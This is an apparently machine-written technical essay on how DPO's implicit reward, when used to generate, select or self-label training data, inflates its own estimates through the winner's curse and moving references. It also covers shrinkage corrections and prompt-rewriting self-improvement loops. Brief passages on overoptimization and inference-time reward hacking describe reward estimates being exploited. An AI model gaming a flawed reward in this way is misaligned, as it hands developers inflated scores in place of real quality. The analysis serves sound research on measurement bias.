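# Self-referential reward estimates and the optimization bias they bring into alignment data

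## How a policy becomes its own reward estimate

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO needs no separate reward model because it computes the score by comparing the language model's own probabilities with those of the model it started from. Developers have since used this score to steer generation, to choose which pairs of responses a judge sees, and to replace the judge. In each case, the score is an estimate that influences the data later used to correct or confirm it, so its mistakes may reinforce themselves.

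### Preference data and the objective

An item of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label that marks one as preferred ($y_w$, the winner) and the other as dispreferred ($y_l$, the loser). A person may assign the label, but Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO and its relatives are now synthetic, with a strong language model rating the outputs of other models. Labels from people, separate reward models and other language models are outside labels, while a self-label is computed from the model in training or its earlier versions.

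To get from labels to a reward, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model. This assumes that every response has some reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. When their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and when they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so we can estimate only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt from comparisons, not the absolute level.

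The language model enters as a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and the aim is to raise reward without moving too far from it. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities:

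$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it generally changes if they trade places. RLHF and DPO share one objective, which a policy $\pi$ should make as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

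The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Deriving DPO

The derivation begins by solving this objective for a fixed reward. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the reward and rescaling so that the total is one:

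$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting it into the objective and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero exactly when $\pi = \pi_r$. The tilted reference $\pi_r$ is therefore the only optimal policy, and any other policy falls short of it by $\beta$ times that policy's KL divergence from $\pi_r$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also proves this. The formula is of little direct use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write.

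DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \big(\pi_r(y \mid x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The intractable term depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model ignores anything that depends on the prompt alone. It cancels. What remains, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, is the implicit reward:

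$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The difference between two such values for the same prompt is the implicit reward gap. DPO fits it to the labels as one would fit any classifier, by minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset. Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to that of the loser, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. That weight is large for pairs which the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order. Even in ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, then, the model's current estimate determines how much each label counts.

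Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the probability of response A from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of response B from 0.04 to 0.02. The implicit reward of A is $0.1 \times \ln 5 = 0.161$, that of B is $0.1 \times \ln 0.5 = -0.069$, and the gap is 0.230. From this gap, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a judge will prefer A to B 56% of the time. A response whose probability is 0.30 both before and after training has an implicit reward of zero, even though the trained policy produces it six times as often as A, because the implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability.

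The example also shows how far the policy can move when $\beta$ is small. The odds of A against B rose tenfold, from 1:4 to 5:2, yet this corresponds to only a 56% preference for A. For a 90% preference, the odds would have to rise by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. Shifts this large are possible because whole responses have very small probabilities. But a small $\beta$ also turns a modest error in the estimated preference into a large error in what the model writes.

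Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The proof assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response freely, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that such a network can express only a subset of reward functions. Its implicit reward may therefore be wrong even when the labels are plentiful and clean.

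### The optimum of its own reward

In RLHF the reward model and the policy are separate networks, and one can ask how well the policy exploits the reward. With DPO there is nothing to ask. Put the implicit reward into the KL-regularized objective and let $q$ be any candidate policy whatever:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

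The reference cancels, and the best choice of $q$ is $\pi_\theta$ itself. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) states and proves this identity. The reward estimate is self-referential in exactly this sense: at every moment of training, the policy that defines the implicit reward is already its KL-regularized optimum.

Two substitutions turn the identity into a statement about scores. With $q = \pi_\theta$ the right-hand side is zero, so the average implicit reward of the policy's own samples is $\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ the penalty on the left is zero, so the average for samples from the reference is $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta)$. Subtracting,

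$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\hat r_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r_\theta] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big].$$

In the example above, if the probabilities of all remaining responses shrink by the same proportion, so that their total falls from 0.95 to 0.93, the two divergences are 0.047 and 0.032. The policy's samples then score 0.0079 higher on average than the reference's.

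In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use the half of this result about reference samples to explain why DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred responses. Developers commonly prepare the reference by fine-tuning it on those same responses, which makes them typical reference samples. The average implicit reward of reference samples has to fall below zero as soon as the policy moves away from the reference.

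If the implicit reward matches the judges' true reward, the policy's samples score higher because they are better, and the gap between the two averages measures the improvement. But the formula contains no labels, so it holds whether a model was trained on careful human judgments, trained on coin flips, or had its weights perturbed at random. If a model scores its new outputs above its old ones, that is evidence only that the model changed.

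To see when the gap misleads, write the implicit reward as the true reward plus an error $e(x,y)$, leaving aside the constant for each prompt. The gap then splits into a true gain and a change in average error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a formula for how the average of any feature of the responses changes between the reference and the optimal policy. Taking the error as the feature and the implicit reward as the reward, it becomes

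$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(e,\ \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

The policy's scores are inflated when it overrates the responses it has made more likely. This is usually the case, because the error is part of the quantity that determines which responses become more likely. If errors are unrelated to true quality across the reference's samples, the covariance cannot be negative. It can be negative when the policy underestimates differences in quality. For example, a policy that has learned only half of each true difference underrates its best responses, so the gap understates the gain. In the numerical example, the whole 0.0079 is error if A and B are actually no better or worse than other responses, and real improvement if the labels were right, but the policy's log-probabilities are the same in both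 cases.

The reward needs to be accurate on the responses the new policy writes, so checking it on a fixed set of responses is not enough. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for corrections to biased rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model with an added length penalty. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They also proved that no score computed only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature, even with access to the true reward. They propose evaluating responses from the optimized policy and tracking several features at once.

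### Three uses of the estimate

Once a developer gathers new data during training, the implicit reward can affect that data at three points, with different risks.

The implicit reward can shape what the model generates. It affects ordinary sampling, since the policy is the reference model reweighted by the implicit reward, and it affects search more strongly. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers (beams) at each step, on a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarize forum posts. Searching for probable text under such a model means searching for high implicit reward, with a term for the reference model's probabilities. Using five beams improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. The researchers took this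 as a sign of overoptimization, in which the estimated reward keeps rising after true quality stops improving.

The estimate can also determine which pairs get labeled. Suppose a developer has two responses to each of 10,000 prompts and can pay for 1,000 judgments. A selection rule might compute the implicit reward gap of every pair and send the pairs with the largest gaps to an outside judge. The method Active Preference Learning ranks its candidates in roughly this way. The judge's labels correct the estimate's errors on those pairs, but errors on the other pairs can go uncorrected. For example, if the model wrongly rates a good and a bad response as equal, the rule will skip that pair.

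Finally, the estimate can supply the labels for new training data. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) have a DPO-trained model write several responses to a prompt, compute the implicit reward of each, and label the highest-scoring response the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. The model then trains on these labels with no outside judgment of the new responses. They warn that the implicit reward is an imperfect proxy for human preference, so they mix some of the original preference data into every round.

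### Repeated rounds and the moving reference

All three uses matter most when training is repeated. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) describes the standard loop of online RLHF: fit a reward to the preference data so far, update the policy to maximize it, sample new pairs from the updated policy, and have people label them. Iterative DPO fits the reward and updates the policy in a single step, so each round consists of generating pairs, labeling them and training on them.

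The developer then has to decide what the next round's reference should be. Keeping the original model means that every round pays for its total distance from the start. Many developers instead promote the latest policy to be the new reference. The implicit reward is then zero for every response at the start of each round, and afterwards it records only what the latest round changed. The full change since the beginning is the sum of the rounds:

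$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_T}{\pi_0} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}.$$

The objective no longer ties the model to its starting point. Suppose that, for responses A and B from earlier, perfect labels show in every round that A's reward exceeds B's by 0.230. With a fixed reference, the odds of A against B settle at 2.5 to 1, however often training repeats. With a moving reference, they are 2.5 to 1 after one round, 25 to 1 after two and 250 to 1 after three. In general, $T$ exact rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) describes the same accumulation for a related training method, and notes that each later round draws its data from a sharper policy.

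There are good reasons to accept this. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues that when later rounds contain preferred responses the original model would almost never write, a fixed reference makes the implicit reward gap so large that the DPO loss flattens and the model stops learning. A moving reference can also improve results. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared moving and fixed references on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same $\beta$. The moving reference reached 83.9% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 51.2% on the harder MATH benchmark, against 79.9% and 48.0% for the fixed one. The paper adds that a moving reference in effect maximizes the reward with no KL penalty, and that the variety of the model's solutions fell quickly.

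Errors accumulate in the same way. If the labels in one round introduce a mistake into the policy, that mistake becomes part of the next reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) identifies this as a route by which noisy preferences distort later objectives. The next round's reward starts from zero, so it doesn't reflect the mistake, and only new labels that contradict the mistake will undo it. Self-labels are unlikely to contradict it. Chen, Liu and colleagues compute theirs from the ratio between the two most recent policies, so the winning response is, apart from a correction for length, the one whose probability the previous round raised the most.

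### What the loop might do

Whether a self-guided reward estimate biases its own data depends on three effects, which can produce similar symptoms but call for different remedies.

Selection on noise needs only an estimate with random errors and a step that favors high estimates. Even if the errors average zero over all options, they average above zero over the selected ones, so those options tend to turn out worse than estimated. This is called the winner's curse, and its size depends on how noisy the estimates are and how many options compete. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes it for policies that are optimized and evaluated on the same data. In a training loop, new labels may correct the overrated response, or the next round may reinforce it.

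Other estimates are inflated on purpose. If a model never samples some kind of response, nobody labels it, and a wrongly low estimate can go uncorrected forever. Deliberate optimism raises the estimate where evidence is thin, so that the model samples those responses and they get labeled. Self-Exploring Language Models, a variant of DPO, adds a bonus term for this purpose. Li and colleagues dispute that existing bonuses of this kind reach the neglected responses. The intended overestimate is in any case temporary, and outside labels should remove it.

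When labels are perfect, a policy can drift without any mistaken estimate. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) assume that the exact probability of every preference is known and let each round's policy influence both the responses compared in the next round and the next reference. They prove that, under a close relative of DPO, the policy can then oscillate forever when preferences form a cycle, or collapse onto a few responses when preferences form a consistent order. They find similar results for DPO itself. The odds of 250 to 1 in the example above arose this way, from labels that were always correct. More labeling would reduce the noise that a winner's curse depends on, but it would not change those odds.

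## Why choosing by a noisy estimate overstates the winner

The winner's curse takes its name from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described what happens when companies bid for the right to drill on the same land. Nobody knows how much oil is there, so each company relies on its own estimate, and the highest bid tends to come from a company whose estimate is too high. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their conclusion that a company's estimates can be right on average for all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins, and supports it with a formal model. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins in a classroom. The average bid will very probably fall well below the value of the coins, because people are cautious, but the winning bid will exceed that value.

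Even without rival bidders, a person who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than the estimate. Harrison and March (1984) called this postdecision surprise, and Smith and Winkler named it again in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) uses "winner's curse" for all of these cases and classes them as regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually due in part to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

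The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the project with the highest estimate may well be the best one available, even though its estimate tends to be too high. It also describes an analyst who picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations, then averages the estimated payoffs of those picks to value the whole plan. Each choice adds a small error that is upward on average, so including more situations makes the average more precise but no less inflated. The same mistake occurs when a developer keeps the higher-scoring of two responses to each of 10,000 prompts and then reports the average score of the responses kept.

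### The size of the overstatement

Take $K$ responses to one prompt that all have the same true reward $r$. Let the estimate for response $k$ be $r + s_e Z_k$, where the $Z_k$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and $s_e$ is the standard deviation of the error. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of them is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \hat r_k\big] = r + s_e\,\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)\big].$$

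For two responses we can find $\kappa_K$ by hand. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ has mean zero. Their difference is normal with variance 2, so its absolute value has mean $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, and half of that is 0.56. For larger $K$, let $\Phi(z)$ be the chance that one draw falls below $z$. The chance that all $K$ draws fall below $z$ is then $\Phi(z)^K$. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and the mean of that density is

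$$\kappa_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, K\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{K-1}\, dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Numerical integration gives the values below.

| Number of candidates $K$ | Overstatement of the highest, in units of $s_e$ | Overstatement of the gap between highest and lowest, in units of $s_e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.06 |
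| 8 | 1.42 | 2.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.02 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 4 to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 100 adds another 0.74. The overstatement is also proportional to the noise, so halving $s_e$ halves it at every $K$. Halving the noise takes four times as many independent measurements.

Real differences between the candidates reduce the curse, though less than one might expect. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. With no spacing, the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, as in the table. When neighboring options differ by one standard deviation, the truly best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, but the average shortfall is still 0.54.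 It drops to 0.21 at a spacing of two and 0.07 at three. The original paper gave only 0.22 for a spacing of one because of an error in the simulation. Even when the best option is chosen, its estimate tends to be too high, because it is more likely to rank first when its own error is favorable.

The noise in an implicit reward comes from training, so the reward doesn't scatter in the way that an oil company's estimates do. Computing it twice for the same response and model gives the same number. But a developer who had collected different labels, or shuffled the same labels into a different order, would have trained a slightly different policy, which would give that response a different implicit reward. The normally distributed errors in the calculation represent this variation among the models the developer might have trained.

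Such errors are unlikely to be independent across responses to one prompt. A policy that overrates one of two nearly identical answers will usually overrate the other. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected overstatement shrinks to $s_e\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\kappa_K$, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. Choosing among sixteen rewordings of one answer should therefore overstate the winner by much less than choosing among sixteen different answers.

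### Pairing the highest with the lowest

Iterative DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, as in the bootstrapping method of Chen, Liu and colleagues. Among $K$ equally good responses, the highest looks better than it is by $s_e\kappa_K$ on average, and the lowest looks worse by the same amount because the normal distribution is symmetric. The implicit reward gap therefore averages $2 s_e \kappa_K$ when the true gap is zero. Any error common to all the responses cancels in the difference, so $s_e$ needs to cover only the errors that differ between them.

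If $s_e = 0.5$, the average gap is 1.03 with four candidates and 1.77 with sixteen. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps imply a 74% and an 85% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response, but the real chance is 50%. If an outside judge labels such pairs, about half the labels will contradict the ranking, and training on them will pull the gap back toward zero. But if the policy labels the pairs itself, every label agrees with the ranking, and DPO widens the gap even though it was only noise.

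The practice looks better when the responses really differ. Let true rewards vary across responses with standard deviation $s_r$, again following a normal distribution. Of any measured difference between two responses, a fraction

$$h = \frac{s_r^2}{s_r^2 + s_e^2}$$

is real on average. The highest-to-lowest gap averages $2\kappa_K\sqrt{s_r^2+s_e^2}$ as measured and $h$ times that in truth. With $s_r = s_e$ and four candidates, the measured gap is 2.91 times $s_e$ and the true gap half of it, 1.46. A developer who generated only two responses would have an average measured gap of 1.60 and a true gap of 0.80. Taking the extremes of four thus nearly doubles the true gap, and it also makes the order more reliable. The estimate puts a random pair in the wrong order one time in four, but it does so only about one time in fourteen for a pair whose measured gap is 2.91. The developer gets better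 pairs and a more exaggerated idea of how much better their winners are.

A selection rule that compares prompts can exaggerate the gap further. The developer with two responses to each of 10,000 prompts can pay for 1,000 judgments, and the rule picks the 1,000 pairs with the largest implicit reward gaps. If all the responses are equally good, the size of the gap averages 1.13 times $s_e$ over all the pairs and 2.92 times $s_e$ over the selected ones. In this case the judge labels the pairs where the estimate is most wrong, which is a reason to use the rule as long as the judge is an outside one.

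Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the same problem in best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. They prove that, for best-of-$n$ and some related methods, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as selection becomes stronger or changes direction exactly once. Developers worry about overoptimization, where the true reward rises and then falls. The normal model above can't produce this pattern, because the winner's true reward exceeds the average by $h\kappa_K\sqrt{s_r^2+s_e^2}$, which keeps growing with $K$, as does the overstatement. For the true reward to fall, the errors must have some further property. For example, a few responses might have enormous errors, or the error might rise with some feature that the selection favors at the expense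 of quality.

### Shrinking the estimate

If a fraction $h$ of a measured difference is real, the obvious correction is to multiply by $h$. Let $m$ be the average true reward of the responses to the prompt. The shrunken estimate is

$$\tilde r_k = m + h\,(\hat r_k - m).$$

In the example with four candidates and $s_r = s_e$, the highest estimate lies $1.46\,s_e$ above the average. Shrinking this gap by half gives $0.73\,s_e$, the winner's average true advantage.

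The correction does not depend on $K$. It starts with a prior distribution for the true rewards, here normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s_r$, and updates it on the estimates. The result $\tilde r_k$ is the average true reward of response $k$ given the estimates. A rule that chooses using only the estimates adds no information about the true rewards, so the average of $\tilde r$ over the chosen responses equals the average of their true rewards. This holds whether the rule chooses the response with the highest estimate of four, the highest of a thousand, or the third-lowest. According to *The optimizer’s curse*, Smith and Winkler and a second group of statisticians independently arrived at Bayesian corrections of this kind.

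When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which option ranks first as well as the estimated values. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 0.30, and an estimate of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2 shrinks to 0.96, so the second option is the better choice. This may matter for implicit rewards, which add up a log-ratio for every token, the short unit of text that a language model generates at each step. Errors can accumulate over more terms in a long response. Ranking by the raw score would then put too many long responses at both the top and the bottom of the list.

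When all the estimates are equally noisy, however, shrinkage does not change their ranking, because it pulls each one toward the same average by the same factor. It therefore makes no difference to a developer who uses the implicit reward only to decide which of two responses wins. Shrinkage helps if the developer uses the size of the gap, for instance by discarding pairs whose shrunken gap is too small or by giving them less weight in training.

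It also has a simple meaning for the policy. Multiplying every implicit reward by $h$ gives the implicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, of a different policy:

$$\pi_h(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-h}\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{h}.$$

With $h = 0.5$, this policy lies halfway between the reference and the trained policy on a logarithmic scale. In the earlier example, training moved the odds of response A against response B from 1:4 to 5:2, with an implicit reward gap of 0.230. Halving the gap to 0.115 gives odds of about 0.79 to 1, so the shrunken policy slightly favors B, which the reference also favored.

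All of this depends on knowing $h$, which hierarchical models estimate from the data. The variance of the estimates is the sum of the true variance and the error variance, so subtracting a known error variance leaves the true one. The normal shape of the prior also matters, because if most true differences are tiny and a few are large, a single factor shrinks the large ones too much. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses this by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor alongside a scale common to all of them. No such refinement removes errors that are counted as real variation. If a reward estimate consistently overrates confident answers, their scores will separate from the rest just as the scores of truly better answers would, and a hierarchical model will include that spread in $s_r$.

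### Errors that survive a fresh sample

The alternative to correcting the winner's score is to choose using one set of data and evaluate the choice using a separate set. Errors in the second set don't influence the choice, so they average zero for the winner as they do for any other option. Splitting the data leaves less for each purpose. Cross-fitting reduces this loss by using each half of the data to evaluate the choice made on the other half. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that cross-fitting performs best when the competing treatments are similar, and that resampling methods often have low mean squared error when the treatments differ moderately.

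A second sample helps only with errors that change from one sample to the next. Let us write the error in a reward estimate as

$$e(x,y) = b(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y).$$

The random part $\varepsilon$ depends on which data the developer happened to collect. The systematic part $b$ would appear again in any model of the same design trained on data of the same kind. Choosing the highest estimate favors responses for which both parts are positive. A second such model trained on separate data has a new $\varepsilon$ but the same $b$, so its estimates still contain part of the first model's error.

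*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows how large the overstatement can be, using an example without noise. A treatment's dose can range from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises in a straight line up to a dose of 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited data, spread evenly over all doses, but fits a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is only about 6% of the maximum benefit. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst picks a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the maximum and the true benefit is zero. A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and endorse the same dose.

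The analyst's mistake was to use a model that couldn't express the truth. A more flexible model avoids that mistake but needs regularization, a pull toward small or simple effects that keeps it from fitting noise. The paper shows that this pull can also produce an illusory gain. In its example, an agency has sent almost every refugee to city B and hardly any to city A. A refugee's outcome depends on a personal characteristic, not on the city. Because nearly all the data come from B, the analyst can hardly distinguish an effect of the characteristic everywhere from an effect that exists only in B. The regularized model predicts that the characteristic matters half as much in A as in B. Assigning refugees by its predictions sends people with unfavorable values of the characteristic to A, which appears to raise the average outcome but changes nothing. This illusory gain can persist even as the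 sample grows and the prediction error on historical data shrinks toward zero.

The researchers then simulated a larger version of the refugee problem, with 43 locations and refugees whose characteristics resembled those of real refugees in the United States. They built the simulation so that no reassignment within the locations' capacities could change the expected employment rate. Gradient-boosted decision trees trained on 33,000 simulated refugees still predicted an employment gain of around 60% from the assignment optimized using their predictions. Retraining the trees on resampled data reduced this false gain but left much of it in place. Resampling didn't help a regularized linear model at all, because the model reproduced its own error each time. It removed most of the bias for a type of random forest, though the researchers saw sizable errors in other versions of the simulation. An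 evaluation based only on actual employment outcomes was unbiased, but with 43 locations it was too noisy to be very informative.

A reward estimate can generalize wrongly, as the fitted line does. In a typical preference dataset, longer answers may win more often because they tend to be more complete. A policy trained on it can learn to reward length itself, and then overrate answers padded with repetition, which are rare in the dataset. Suppose sixteen responses are equally good, but their scores contain a systematic error from length, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The total error has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the highest-scoring response is overrated by 0.88 on average. The systematic error accounts for 64% of the total variance, and so for 0.57 of the overstatement. Rescoring that response with a second model, trained on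 different labels from the same source, would remove the other 0.32, but the response would still appear 0.57 better than it is.

Collecting more labels of the same kind would make the two models agree more closely, because it reduces random error but not systematic error. Their agreement would look like better evidence, but it would show only that they share the systematic error. New judgments of the selected responses can reveal that error, just as real employment outcomes can in the refugee problem, but only if the new judges don't share it. If the original labelers preferred length for its own sake, they will favor the padded answer again when asked.

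Bastani and colleagues propose selecting a policy both for its estimated benefit and for how strongly a later test on separate real outcomes is likely to support it. In their analysis, the policy with the strongest expected support stays close to the one that gathered the data and makes a small improvement that the test can confirm. The KL penalty in DPO keeps the policy close to a reference for a similar reason, but if the reference moves, the policy can leave, step by step, the region where its reward estimate is reliable.

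### The curse in loops that rewrite their own prompts

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a small selection set and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule the researchers call greedy acceptance. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." and used the same selection set in every round. Accuracy on 600 items held out from selection provided a close estimate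 of true accuracy.

Their selection model extends the calculation above to candidates that compete with an incumbent. The measured gain of candidate $k$ is

$$\hat\Delta_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k.$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the true gain, $\eta_k$ is an error peculiar to the candidate, and $c$ is an error common to all four. If the incumbent happens to do badly on the sixteen selection items, for instance, every candidate looks better than it should. The common error has no effect on which candidate comes first, but it can decide whether the loop accepts that candidate. On a fresh selection set $c$ averages zero, and the expected overstatement of the best candidate is

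$$(1-h)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+s_\eta^2}, \qquad h=\frac{s^2}{s^2+s_\eta^2},$$

where $s$ is the spread of the true gains and $s_\eta$ that of the individual errors. The square of the total error is $v/n$ for $n$ items, with $v$ between about 0.03 and 0.2 in these experiments. At $v = 0.1$, the error of a measured gain is about 8 percentage points with 16 items and 2 points with 256.

The acceptance step also selects for error. Suppose a candidate's true effect is a loss equal to one standard deviation of the error. Its measured gain is unbiased before the acceptance decision. But the loop accepts the candidate only if the error is large enough to hide the loss, and among accepted candidates the error averages 1.53 standard deviations. This matters because bad candidates were common. Once a loop had replaced its one-sentence starting instruction, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the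 current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

Hu and Tang compared the model's predictions with 72 changes that loops accepted in their first round, when no earlier choice had used the selection set. The predictions used the distribution of true effects from a separate pilot. The last column of the table below gives the final selection-set score minus held-out accuracy, as a range over four combinations of model and task.

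| Selection items | First-round overstatement, observed | First-round overstatement, predicted | Final score minus held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points | 13 to 20 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points | 5 to 12 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points | 1 to 5 points |

The predicted and observed values at 16 items match more closely than the evidence warrants. The comparison rests on 21 accepted changes, and the predictions for individual settings missed by several points in both directions. On TREC with the smallest model, the observed value was 1.9 and the predicted value was 5.9, while on Banking77 they were 12.9 and 7.0. The researchers interpret the result as agreement on average. They measured the final inflation in a study with eight runs for each setting, after fixing its design and hypotheses in advance. The decline from 16 to 256 items was large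 in all four settings, although on Banking77 it was just short of statistical significance.

After the first round, accepted changes overstated their gain by less than the model would predict for a fresh selection set. With 16 items, the overstatement was 5.2 points when the incumbent had itself won an earlier round, compared with 9.7 in the fresh-set calculation. Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky incumbent may become locked in, because every later candidate has to beat its inflated score. Unless a candidate benefits from the same luck, it needs a real improvement or an even larger error. Lock-in would slow the growth of the inflation but also keep out some real improvements, though the evidence for the second effect is weak. In late rounds, about 14% of candidates appeared better than the incumbent by less than 1.8 points, which is too little to distinguish from no improvement with 600 items.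 Hu and Tang tried drawing a new selection set every round in one setting, with three runs, and it didn't raise the final gain.

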